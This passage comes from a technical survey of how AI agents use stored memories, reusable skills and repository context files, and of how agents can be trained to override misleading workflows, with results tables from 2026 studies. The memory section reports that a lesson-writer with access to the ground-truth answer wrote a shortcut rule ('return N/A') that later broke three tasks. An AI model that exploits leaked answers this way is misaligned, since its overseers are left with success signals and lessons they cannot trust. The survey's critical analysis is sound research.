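The health-record and driving agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. Strict selection more than doubled the health-record agent's accuracy. The network agent's results hardly changed under any policy, and its 3-point gain from strict selection could be due to chance.

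A simple model shows how stored errors can build up. Suppose a hypothetical agent makes a mistake 20% of the time when its retrieved example is right and 80% of the time when the example is wrong. If w is the share of wrong records in its memory, its error rate is

x = 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w)

If the system stores everything, new records gradually outnumber the original ones and w approaches x, which gives a long-run error rate of 50%. A judge that keeps every correct record and rejects half of the wrong ones lowers this rate to about 31%, and a perfect judge lowers it to 20%.

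The health-record results suggest that an imperfect judge can still be useful. There, the coarse judge accepted an attempt whenever the agent signaled that it had finished the task. It accepted about 1,780 attempts, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the new records must have been wrong. Accuracy was still far higher than with the add-all policy, perhaps because the judge kept out unfinished attempts. In driving, however, the agent did worse with the coarse judge than when it added no new records.

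The strict results are closer to a best case than to what a designer can expect. Xiong and colleagues describe the strict judge as a human evaluator, but they simulated it with the ground truth. In real use, the right answer is often unknown, and paying a person to check every attempt would cancel much of the benefit of using an agent. Strict selection is most practical where checking is easy, such as when a program has a good set of tests.

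Even a check against the right answer can let a bad lesson through if the agent got the answer by luck. *Hippo* (2026) describes a task on the GitLab copy in WebArena that asked which of the user's repositories had more than 100 stars. None did, so the right answer was "N/A". The program that wrote lessons had access to this answer, and its lesson was to return "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold, without explaining how to check. The agent was given this lesson in three related tasks and answered "N/A" in all of them, although suitable repositories existed. It failed all eight attempts at each task.

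A later version of the system hid the right answer from the lesson-writer and excluded lucky successes. Its lesson was to open the list of the user's projects, sort it by stars and check the counts. The agent then solved all three tasks in all eight attempts. *Hippo* doesn't credit the improvement to either change, because both were present.

### Deleting records

Xiong and colleagues also tested rules for removing records. Periodic deletion removes records that the agent rarely uses, which for the health-record agent means any record that no search has returned in the last 200 tasks. History-based deletion removes records that searches have returned at least five times with poor average results. Combined deletion evidently removes records that meet either condition, because it leaves the health-record agent with 248 records, fewer than periodic deletion (302) or history-based deletion (784).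 The published formula multiplies the two tests, which would mean deleting only records that meet both conditions.

With the strict judge, combined deletion raised the health-record agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.9% while removing three quarters of its memory. The driving and network agents scored within about a point of their earlier results while keeping far fewer records. With the coarse judge, history-based deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, presumably because the judge's errors led to good examples being deleted.

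Many of the records that history-based deletion removed closely matched new tasks but did not lead to similar outputs. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. The agent gets little help from the example and has to rely on its own reasoning, but it doesn't copy the wrong solution.

History-based deletion relies on averages, so it can't solve the tomato problem. If most searches that return the heating record are for heating tasks, the record's average stays high. It isn't deleted, and it can still mislead the agent on the occasional cooling task.

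### Keeping trajectories and discarding rules

Wang and colleagues ask whether an agent should keep the rules it derives. They compare four memory designs, which store trajectories, rules, both, or trajectories with temporary guidance. In the last design, which they call Anti-Persistence, the agent can write guidance from the retrieved trajectories before each task. After the task, it discards the guidance and saves only the new trajectory and its outcome.

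Anti-Persistence has four ways, or modes, of using the retrieved trajectories. It can show them to the agent unchanged, extract action patterns from successes, write a higher-level strategy from successes, or write a list of mistakes to avoid from failures. To choose a mode m, it looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and calculates

score(m) = r̂(m) + c√(ln n / n_m)

Here r̂(m) is the mode's average reward on those tasks, weighted towards recent and similar ones. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus a small penalty if writing the guidance took an extra model call. Of the n tasks, n_m used mode m, so the second term raises the scores of modes the system has seldom tried. With c = 0.5, a mode with an average reward of 0.65 that was used in two of ten tasks scores 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19. The system uses the mode with the highest score.

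The agents trained for ten rounds of 50 tasks and then attempted new tasks with their memories frozen. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. ReAct has no memory of earlier tasks, and ExpeL is an earlier method that derives general rules from trajectories.

| Model | Test | ReAct | ExpeL | Trajectories | Rules | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
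| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 29.3 | 7.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| | WebShop | 33.3 | 38.0 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| | ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 70.4 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| | WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| | ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
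| | WebShop | 43.3 | 38.6 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| | ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.3 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence had the best score in seven of the nine settings. With Gemma, storing both trajectories and rules did better on ScienceWorld, and Reflexion did slightly better on ALFWorld (98.0%).

ExpeL's results vary most between models. On ALFWorld, it lowered Llama-4-Scout's score from 29.3% with no memory to 7.2%, but raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 70.4% to 88.0%. Llama may write worse rules or follow good ones badly, and the experiment doesn't show which.

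Anti-Persistence differs from the other designs in several ways, so its lead could come from choosing modes well rather than from discarding guidance. A separate comparison changed only whether the system stored the guidance after use. On ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout scored 54.7% when the system discarded guidance and 26.7% when it stored it, the latter slightly below its score with no memory. On WebShop, it scored 46.3% with discarding and 34.0% with storing. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, discarding added 3.3 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on WebShop.

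The size of the advantage is less certain because it seems to depend on the settings. When the researchers changed how many records Qwen3-Coder-Next retrieved or how fast old outcomes lost weight, every alternative they report did worse than the default. On WebShop, the alternatives scored between 44.7% and 50.0%, below the 50.7% for plain trajectory memory, but on ALFWorld they all still beat it. If the researchers chose the defaults after seeing these results, the main table overstates the method's advantage.

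Other research has found lessons more useful than trajectories. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent memories from other kinds of programming task. Across six benchmarks, GPT-5 mini solved an average of 52.3% of tasks with no memory, 53.4% with raw trajectories and 56.0% with short general insights. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. They conclude that trajectories contain details that distract the agent when the task is different.

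The two results are compatible. General advice such as "check the output before submitting" applies to more tasks than a list of commands does. But Kim and colleagues wrote all the memories before the test began, so a bad insight could not influence new trajectories and lead to another bad insight. In Wang and colleagues' study, that cycle could repeat many times.

Some rules are also worth keeping. In a test on 30 tasks from AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% with no supplied skills, 40% with useful ones and 20% with harmful ones. GPT-5.5 had written the skills in pairs that covered the same topic, with a correct rule in one and an incorrect rule in the other. The agent completed about one task fewer with harmful skills than with none, which is too small a difference to show that the skills did harm. Even the gap of about six tasks between useful and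 harmful skills could be due to chance.

Filtering rules before storing them had mixed results. On WebShop, using GPT-5.5 to vet new skills raised the rules-only design's score from 38.7% to 46.0%. Permanently adding the vetted skills to Anti-Persistence lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%.

### Do deleted errors come back?

These experiments show that stored rules can hurt an agent, but they don't show that errors lead to new errors. A bad rule does damage every time the agent retrieves it, even if it never leads to another bad rule.

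To look for re-creation, Wang and colleagues traced each new rule back to the older rules in the agent's context when it produced the trajectories behind the new rule. They flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of six settings, new rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged than those without one. The largest gap was 55 points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

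The researchers caution that this is only an association. If tasks that involve cooling food are harder than the rest, any rule about cooling will appear alongside more failures and may be flagged even if it is correct. Later rules about cooling will tend to descend from it and be flagged for the same reason, without inheriting any error. The published figures also omit the number of rules in each group, so the 55-point gap could be based on very few rules.

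A more direct test would give an agent a rule known to be false, delete it after several tasks, and count how often the system writes the rule again, compared with a system that never had it. Anti-Persistence would need the same test because it discards its guidance but keeps the trajectories that the guidance shaped, and the system can draw the same wrong lesson from them before the next task.

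## Reusable manuals that are relevant but wrong for the task

A manual for a whole class of tasks should transfer better than a record of one task, such as how an agent heated a tomato, because it leaves out details specific to one case. Software agents now get such manuals as skills and repository context files. Either kind can be accurate, up to date and on the right subject, and an agent that follows it can still get the task wrong.

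### Skills and context files

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) defines a skill as a reusable package of files that describes a procedure for a class of tasks. The package must include a file called SKILL.md and can also include scripts, templates, reference documents and worked examples. SKILL.md begins with a name and a short description of when the skill applies, followed by written instructions. The agent normally sees the descriptions of its skills first and opens the full instructions if one seems to fit its task. A user can also load a skill directly with a command.

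Anyone can publish a skill. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Skills-Bench* that Skills.sh, a website that lists skills, had about 90,000 in early 2026 and more than 1.55 million by September. They note that users have no standard way to test whether a skill helps before installing it.

A context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains instructions for a single software project and often goes out of date. In the 138 tasks that Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) collected for *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, the files average 641 words. They typically contain an overview of the code, the commands for building and testing it, and style rules. The harness puts the whole file into the agent's context at the start of a session, whatever the task. Many harnesses also have a command that makes the agent write the file.

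### Right subject, wrong assumptions

Whoever writes a skill has to make assumptions about future tasks, such as where new files belong, which settings matter and how much testing is enough. This flaw occurs when those assumptions don't hold for the current task. It is similar to misaligned guidance, but the mismatch is often with what the user asked for rather than with the state of the environment. As with stale guidance, proofreading won't reveal the flaw.

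*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to build a demonstration program that would search a set of documents and pass the best passages to a language model. Users had to be able to configure the length of the passages, their overlap, the number retrieved, and the language model's parameters. The skill contained an example with the three search settings but none for the model. The agent made only the search settings configurable, so it failed a test. In another run of the same task, with a different choice of skill, the agent added a field for the model's name and passed.

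The example would have been fine for a program that always uses the same model. The agent apparently treated the example as a complete list of settings, even though the task plainly stated the fourth requirement. Agents given an incomplete repair plan seem to have made a similar mistake when they stopped reproducing bugs.

### Paired runs and 307 cases

An agent that fails with a skill might also have failed without it. Dong and colleagues therefore compare pairs of runs that share the same task, tests, files, harness and model (Claude Opus 4.6) and differ only in the skill. The reference run has either no skill or another skill on the same subject. The tasks come from earlier versions of SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench, and the researchers added up to five similar public skills for each task.

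They count a failure when the run with the skill fails and the reference run passes. They count a costly success when both runs pass and

min(r_tok, r_time) > 1 and max(r_tok, r_time) > 2

where r_tok and r_time are the tokens and time that the run used, divided by those of the reference run. A costly success therefore used more of both, and more than twice as much of at least one.

Such pairs can also occur by chance. If an agent solves a task half the time regardless of the skill, a quarter of its pairs will consist of a failed run and a successful reference run. Dong and colleagues inspected the 665 candidates by hand and removed duplicates and unclear cases, which left 307. The table shows the main cause they assigned to each.

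| Outcome | Cause | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Requirement implemented wrongly | 46 |
| | Requirement left out | 36 |
| | Procedure too long to finish | 4 |
| | Work put in the wrong place | 24 |
| | Software environment different from the one used for testing | 13 |
| | Skill misleading about when it applies | 2 |
| Costly success | Too much checking | 67 |
| | Needlessly heavy method | 30 |
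| | Too much exploration | 17 |
| | Longer text to process at each step | 46 |
| | Repairs to supporting software | 22 |

Dong and colleagues group the first three causes as faults in carrying out the task, and these account for 86 of the 125 failures. In one such failure, the agent had to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP but left the result as a ratio, so every value was 100 times too small. In a failure caused by the environment, the agent found an old version of a spreadsheet library in the project, installed a newer one elsewhere and checked its work against that, but the tests used the project's version.

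In 114 of the 182 costly successes, the extra cost came from the agent following unnecessary procedure. If a skill contains a checklist for a major change, the agent may work through all of it for a minor one. As with the stale test command, success rates would not reflect the harm.

Only two failures came from a skill that didn't suit the task at all. Dong and colleagues conclude that obviously irrelevant skills are rarely the problem, but this result was likely because they added only public skills whose descriptions closely matched those of the original skills, and the agent could decline to load them.

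They also built SkillTriage, a tool that uses a language model to find the cause of a confirmed case. It compares the two trajectories for specific signs, such as the agent writing to a different folder from the one the task specified. Its diagnosis matched the researchers' exact label in 111 of the 125 failures and 132 of the 182 costly successes. It works only on confirmed cases, so it can help an author repair a harmful skill but doesn't find harmful skills.

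### How often skills do harm

The 307 cases show how skills cause harm, but not how often, because Dong and colleagues looked for failures and kept only clear ones. In 87 of the 125 failures, the successful reference run used another skill, so the agent might also have failed without any skill. Only the other 38 failures are compared with a run that used no skill. Dividing by the 20,664 possible comparisons wouldn't give a meaningful rate, because one failed run can appear in several of them.

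SkillsBench gives a better idea of how often skills hurt performance. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier version in which skills lowered the success rate on 16 of 84 tasks (19%) while raising the average. Some of those drops were probably due to chance. In the current 87-task version, expert-selected skills raise the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness. Every combination improves, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

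That average gain is probably higher than an ordinary user would see, because Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Agents using skills they had written themselves scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than agents with no skills in all three combinations tested. Some of these skills contained errors stated as fact, and in other cases the agent never found the skill it had written or lost working time writing it.

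Like the repair plans, a skill that helps on average can still break some tasks. If g is the share of tasks that an agent solves only with the skill and r is the share that it solves only without it, the change in the success rate is

Δ = g − r

*The Regression Tax* (2026) measured how many tasks skills rescued and how many they broke in nearly 6,000 runs on office tasks, and found that the best skills led mainly because they broke fewer tasks. For example, a skill that rescues 15 tasks out of 100 and breaks 3 is better overall than one that rescues 20 and breaks 12. In some of the broken tasks, the agent followed the skill's procedure instead of doing its own checks, whereas in many inefficient successes it checked too much. In other broken tasks, an installed skill changed the agent's behaviour even though the agent never invoked it.

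Software skills seem to make much less difference. Han and colleagues tested 98 of them, each on ten requirements that a language model derived from the skill's content, which should have favoured the skills. Across four combinations of model and harness, the average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped significantly, two hurt, and 92 had no significant effect.

Even those six need some caution, because testing 98 useless skills at a 5% significance threshold would produce about five apparent effects by chance. The strongest positive result is more convincing because Han and colleagues can explain it. The requirements called for a particular configuration library, viper, which agents never added in half of the runs without the skill. The skill raised the score by 17.7 points, with gains in all four combinations. The most harmful skill lowered the score by 17.0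 points. Agents copied its templates even where these contradicted the task, for example by putting required files in a different place.

Han and colleagues also found that 40 of the 98 skills switched between helping and hurting when the same model ran in a different harness. They conclude that a skill's usefulness depends on the configuration. But if most of the small effects are noise, many would switch by chance.

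What models already know partly explains the gap between the two benchmarks. Within SkillsBench, the gain is 28.8 points on natural science tasks but 11.6 on software tasks, which training covers well.

### Searching a large collection

The skills in SkillsBench also suit their tasks unusually well. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task to find the days on which certain rivers flooded. The task's three skills explain how to download the water levels, give the address of the flood thresholds, and include code for counting the flood days. Li and colleagues screened out skills that contained a task's answer, but a skill can omit the answer and still cover almost every step.

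Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 public skills and had agents search them. An agent could write several queries, inspect the results and keep five skills. The table gives success rates in percent on 84 SkillsBench tasks.

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored skills, with orders to load them | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Tailored skills, loaded if the agent chooses | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
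| Search results, tailored skills in the collection | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Search results, tailored skills removed | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| None | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

Claude's gain shrank from 20 points to 3, partly because of how Claude chose skills. When the tailored skills were directly available, it loaded all of them in only 49% of runs, and adding unrelated skills reduced this to 31%. Search also contributed to the loss, since even Claude's best search method found only about two thirds of the tailored skills.

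Kimi and Qwen scored 2.0 and 0.8 points lower with general skills than with none. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models more. But the standard error is about 3.5 points if the runs are independent, so these differences could be due to chance, as could Claude's remaining 3-point gain. The results show that most of the benefit disappears, but not that the remaining skills do harm. The AppWorld test of harmful skills was also inconclusive.

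*SkillBuffBench* (2026), a plan for a new benchmark, points out that nearly all the evidence on skills comes from agents that receive a hand-picked skill and have no memory of earlier work. It proposes to vary both conditions.

Liu and colleagues also tried rewriting the skills. In one version, the agent reads the task and the retrieved skills, attempts a solution and judges the result without seeing the tests. It then combines the useful parts of the skills into new ones for that task. When the collection included the tailored skills, this raised Claude's success rate from 40.1% to 48.2%, close to the 51.2% it achieved when given them from the start. When the collection didn't include them, the rate went from 38.4% to 37.9%. Although rewriting can remove an assumption that doesn't fit, it can't easily add knowledge that none of the skills contain.

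The method lets the agent rehearse, which might explain some of the gain, but rehearsal alone evidently wasn't enough when the tailored skills were missing. The agent can also misjudge which parts are useful, and Kimi's success rate fell from 33.5% to 26.7% in the setting where Claude's rose. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work with no tailored skills, rewriting raised all three models' scores by 4 to 6 points.

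A version that uses less compute improves each skill in advance, without knowing the task. It raised Claude's rate only from 40.1% to 42.0%. This makes sense if the main problem is that skills don't fit the task, because a program can't adapt a skill to a task it hasn't seen.

### Defects that agents avoid or work around

Skills can also contradict themselves. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, audited 575 skills with a program and checked its findings by hand. They confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies across about two thirds of the skills. A skill for drawing charts, for example, gives the drawing library's version as 6 in one place and 7.9.0 in another. Its documentation also requires sorting the data first, but an example script skips that step.

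Such a defect matters only if the agent's work depends on the defective part and the agent doesn't recover. An agent that writes its own chart code might never run the faulty script. Fan and colleagues therefore built 49 tasks whose most direct solution relies on a defective part of a skill. They ran each task three times per model without the skill, with the original skill and with a minimally repaired one. The first three columns of results give the average share of checks passed. The last two show how often agents with the original skill failed by following the defect, and how often they recovered.

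| Model | No skill | Original | Repaired | Followed | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.4% | 74.1% | 87.7% | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 49.8% | 70.7% | 79.2% | 24% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.9% | 87.0% | 89.3% | 12% | 56% |

Even the defective skills added 18 to 21 points. Agents read the skill in 97% of the 441 runs with the original version, so the models differed mainly in what they did afterwards. Agents followed the defect and failed in 97 runs, and recovered in 155. Documentation that described something the skill's code didn't do accounted for 41 of the 97 failures, more than any other type of defect. Agents usually recovered when the documentation and the code openly contradicted each other.

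Repairing the skills helped almost only in the 97 runs where agents had followed the defect. This is partly true by definition, since Fan and colleagues counted a run as following the defect only if a relevant check failed with the original skill and passed with the repaired one. In 28 other runs, more of the relevant checks failed after the repair than before.

These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because Fan and colleagues designed the tasks to expose the defects and made them hard to avoid. The study does show that counting defects is a poor way to decide which skills to repair first. An author would do better to start with claims that don't match what the code does.

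### Context files that agents follow

A context file is less likely to be irrelevant than a public skill, because it describes the project the agent is working on. Even so, Gloaguen and colleagues found that context files did not generally improve success rates. They tested four combinations of model and harness on 300 bug reports from well-known projects and on their 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known ones. Files written by language models lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes is statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files also raised the cost of running the agents by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second.

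Agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of this gap exists because a file is more likely to mention uv if the project uses it. But on the same tasks, agents used such tools more with a file than without one. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which helps explain the extra cost. The overviews of the code didn't help agents find the right files sooner.

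*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reported a similar result from 288 runs on 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code's success rate was 53.3% without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex's was 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The study is too small to rule out a moderate effect, and Khatri calculates that it would miss even a 30-point effect 43% of the time.

His inspection of the near misses suggests a reason for the lack of improvement. In one task, a program had to renew its login token before the token expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. The project's context file contained nothing that would have corrected this design mistake.

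An agent can follow an instruction file faithfully without benefiting from it. If the file asks for a full round of tests after every change, an obedient agent may do more work to produce the same patch it would have produced without the file. The file would still score well on a check of whether agents comply. An agent that relied on the file selectively would weigh how much work each instruction adds, as well as whether it is accurate, unless the user has made the instruction binding.

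Success rates can also understate a context file's value. Both studies count a patch as successful if it passes the tests, which mostly check whether the code works. A developer may still reject working code because it ignores the project's conventions, and a file that prevents this is useful even if it doesn't raise the success rate.

These files are most likely to help when a project has requirements an agent wouldn't guess. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers write down only such requirements, leave out anything already in the project's general documentation, and do without generated files for now. In one of Khatri's three projects, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and its working time was about a quarter shorter with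 the file. These results come from only five tasks and could be due to chance, but a benefit like this is to be expected when a file includes information the agent could otherwise get only by waiting.

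## Training agents to override bad guidance

Most of the remedies described so far change what an agent reads. They can backfire, as when a warning made the kitchen agent doubt a perfect recipe. Training instead adjusts the model's parameters using many examples. Wang and colleagues, who built Box²-Bench, tried to train models to override misleading workflows while still benefiting from good ones. Other teams have trained agents with faulty tools and users who make unclear requests.

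### Why bad examples alone are ambiguous

Wang and colleagues trained only on bad workflows and kept the good ones for testing. This training doesn't favour an agent that follows workflows selectively over one that ignores them all, because both do equally well when every workflow is bad. Ignoring them all is arguably easier to learn, since it takes no judgement about which workflows are bad.

Training a model only to resist bad guidance can make it reject good guidance too. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained some models only to resist wrong arguments and others to also accept right ones. With Llama-3.1-70B, resist-only training cut the rate at which the model adopted misinformation from 61% to 15%, and balanced training cut it to 23%. But on a test where half the questions called for accepting a correction, the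 resist-only models rejected too many good corrections. Balanced training raised average accuracy on that test from 48.9% to 63.9% across three models.

Measuring only resistance can also hide a loss of accuracy. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%. After resist-only training, the question hardly lowered accuracy, but accuracy before the question averaged only 44% and varied very widely between training runs. The balanced model's accuracy stayed at 73%.

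### Learning from a correct solution

The first stage of Wang and colleagues' training is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. For each task, they took a trajectory that had solved it and had another language model write a plausible but misleading workflow. The model reads the task and the bad workflow, and training makes the successful trajectory more likely. The loss to minimise is

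L_SFT(θ) = −E_x[log π_θ(τ⁺(x) | x, W^B(x))]

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, x is a task, W^B(x) is the bad workflow for that task, and τ⁺(x) is the successful trajectory. The term π_θ(τ⁺(x) | x, W^B(x)) is the probability that the model produces this trajectory given the task and the workflow, and E_x is the average over tasks. The loss falls as that probability rises.

The loss formula includes no good workflows, so two models that behave identically after reading bad ones have the same loss, even if one follows every good workflow and the other follows none.

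The mathematics training set has 2,555 examples, each pairing a problem and a bad workflow with a correct solution. For WebShop, Wang and colleagues split 2,023 successful shopping trips into 8,203 single steps. At each step, the model sees the bad workflow, the history and the current page, and learns to take the next action from the successful trip.

### Rewarding only the outcome

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. It starts from the fine-tuned model and maximises

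J_RL(θ) = E_{x, τ ∼ π_θ(· | x, W^B(x))}[R(x, τ)]

The subscript means that the average is over tasks x and trajectories τ that the model produces after reading the bad workflow. The reward R(x, τ) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise in mathematics, and the environment's own score between 0 and 1 in WebShop. The model can earn the reward with any approach, including one that uses part of the workflow.

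To decide which attempts to encourage, the method compares several attempts at the same task:

Â_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

R_i is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a value of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely, and it limits how far each update can move the model. If all attempts get the same reward, they provide no signal. Wang and colleagues therefore kept only mathematics problems that the fine-tuned model solved between 1 and 15 times out of 16, which left 111 problems.

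This stage also uses only bad workflows, so the same ambiguity remains. Any improvement in the model's use of good workflows would have to come from generalisation.

### Results in mathematics and shopping

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for mathematics and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American school competition. They also trained Qwen3.5-9B for shopping and tested it on 500 WebShop tasks. The table shows success rates in percent and, in the last three columns, the Box² measures in percentage points.

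| Test | Training | None | Good | Bad | Δ_use | Δ_bad | Δ_switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Before | 66.7 | 80.0 | 46.7 | +13.3 | −20.0 | −14.4 |
| | Fine-tuning | 73.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 | −3.3 | −6.7 | −4.4 |
| | Both stages | 73.3 | 80.0 | 56.7 | +6.7 | −16.7 | +1.1 |
| WebShop | Before | 25.2 | 35.6 | 15.4 | +10.4 | −9.8 | −0.1 |
| | Fine-tuning | 30.8 | 33.6 | 30.2 | +2.8 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
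| | Both stages | 32.0 | 34.8 | 30.8 | +2.8 | −1.2 | −0.7 |

Each of the 30 AIME problems is worth 3.3 points. Before fine-tuning, a bad workflow reduced the number of problems solved by six, and a good one increased it by four. After fine-tuning, a bad workflow reduced it by two and a good one reduced it by one. After reinforcement learning, a bad workflow reduced it by five and a good one increased it by two. Each answer is a majority vote over eight attempts, which reduces the effect of luck, but differences of one to three problems are still unreliable with only 30 problems.

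The AIME results don't establish Wang and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning recalibrates the model rather than simply reversing the fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the model became more responsive to good workflows and more vulnerable to bad ones, as it would if the fine-tuning had been partly undone. Its score with bad workflows fell from 20 problems to 17, even though reinforcement learning had rewarded the model for doing well with them.

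The improvement in Δ_switch is also less impressive than it looks, because about half of it came from the model doing worse with partial workflows. The gap between partial and mixed workflows closed by about 15 points after training, as the model's score with partial workflows fell from 81.1% to 73.3% and its score with mixed workflows rose from 66.7% to 74.4%.

The WebShop evidence is firmer because, with 500 tasks, the rise from 15.4% to 30.2% under bad workflows is more than five times its standard error. The further rise to 30.8% amounts to only three tasks. However, the fine-tuned model scores almost the same with a bad workflow as with none, and only 2.8 points higher with a good one. It behaves much like an agent that ignores workflows, although it may benefit slightly from good ones.

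Some of the gain is probably unrelated to workflows, since both models also improved without one after fine-tuning, by 6.7 points on AIME and 5.6 on WebShop. The model trained on mathematics learned from correct solutions produced by Qwen3-8B, a larger model, so it may have become better at mathematics in general. Training another copy on the same solutions without workflows would separate this effect from that of training with workflows, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

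Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how many of the workflows are bad, as does whether to keep workflows at all. On WebShop, the model with both stages of training beats the original when more than about 5% of the workflows are bad, because it scores 0.8 points lower with good workflows and 15.4 points higher with bad ones. On AIME, the fine-tuned model beats the original only if more than a third of the workflows are bad. The model with both stages matches the original with good workflows and solves three more problems with bad ones.

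In the second stage, Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting the model's average reward without a workflow from its reward with a bad one, so an attempt counted as good only if it beat the model's unaided average. Neither this reward nor the original was consistently better. This is unsurprising, because subtracting the same number from the reward for every attempt at a task doesn't change which behaviour earns the highest average reward. A reward based on comparing the model's use of good and bad workflows would address the ambiguity.

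### Does the training transfer to memory and peer advice?

A model that had learned selective reliance in general should also use it with other sources. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave the WebShop models 30 questions about stored records, asking each question with a sound note, with a corrupted note and with no note. The sound note was enough to answer the question, and the corrupted note contained one false detail that led to a wrong answer. The models could also search the original archive. Each model attempted each question three times per condition, for a total of 90 attempts in each condition.

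| Training | Correct, no note | Correct, sound note | Correct, corrupted note | Searched, sound note | Searched, corrupted note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 21.1% | 95.6% | 10.0% | 72.2% | 65.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 28.9% | 92.2% | 14.4% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Both stages | 25.6% | 94.4% | 13.3% | 66.7% | 74.4% |

Training did not reduce the harm done by corrupted notes, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it made the models more robust to corrupted memory. With a corrupted note, the models gave 9 correct answers before training, 13 after fine-tuning and 12 after both stages. Without a note, they gave 19, 26 and 23. The corrupted note therefore reduced the number of correct answers by 10 before training, 13 after fine-tuning and 11 after both stages.

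Checking increased after training. Before training, the model searched the archive less often with a corrupted note than with a sound one. After both stages, it searched more often with the corrupted note, as a selective agent should. However, the differences are only six or seven attempts out of 90 and could be due to chance.

When the note was corrupted, only attempts that searched the archive produced correct answers, and most of those attempts still failed. After both stages, the model searched in 67 of the 90 attempts and got 12 right. The archive is hard for these models to use, since they always searched it when they had no note and still answered at most 29% correctly.

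The test of peer advice used four copies of a model, each with its own memory, working together on the AIME problems. They attempted each problem five times, for a total of 150 episodes. Success rose from 18.0% to 22.7% after fine-tuning, then fell to 18.7% after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues also counted how often a peer led an agent to change a wrong answer to a right one (a repair) or a right answer to a wrong one (a corruption). The original model had two of each. The model had 11 repairs and one corruption after fine-tuning, and five repairs and three corruptions after reinforcement learning as well.

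The 11 repairs are the best sign of transfer in either test, but better mathematical ability would also produce repairs, because an agent that can solve a problem can also spot a peer's mistake. To test reliance on peers separately from mathematical ability, a researcher would have to control whether the peers' advice was right, as Box²-Bench does with workflows.

### How noise affects agents

An agent with a perfect guide can still receive bad information from its user or its tools. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "noise" and adds it to existing tests of customer service, everyday services and search. User noise includes ambiguous, contradictory or irrelevant instructions, changes of topic, and questions that probe the limits of the agent's knowledge. Tool noise includes failed calls, truncated results, false or misleading content, and excess detail.

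They derived these types from logs of real conversations, then had a language model rewrite what the agent receives. They tuned this model's instructions to solve

θ* = arg max_θ L_deg(A_ref, G(x; θ)), subject to I_solvable(G(x; θ)) = 1

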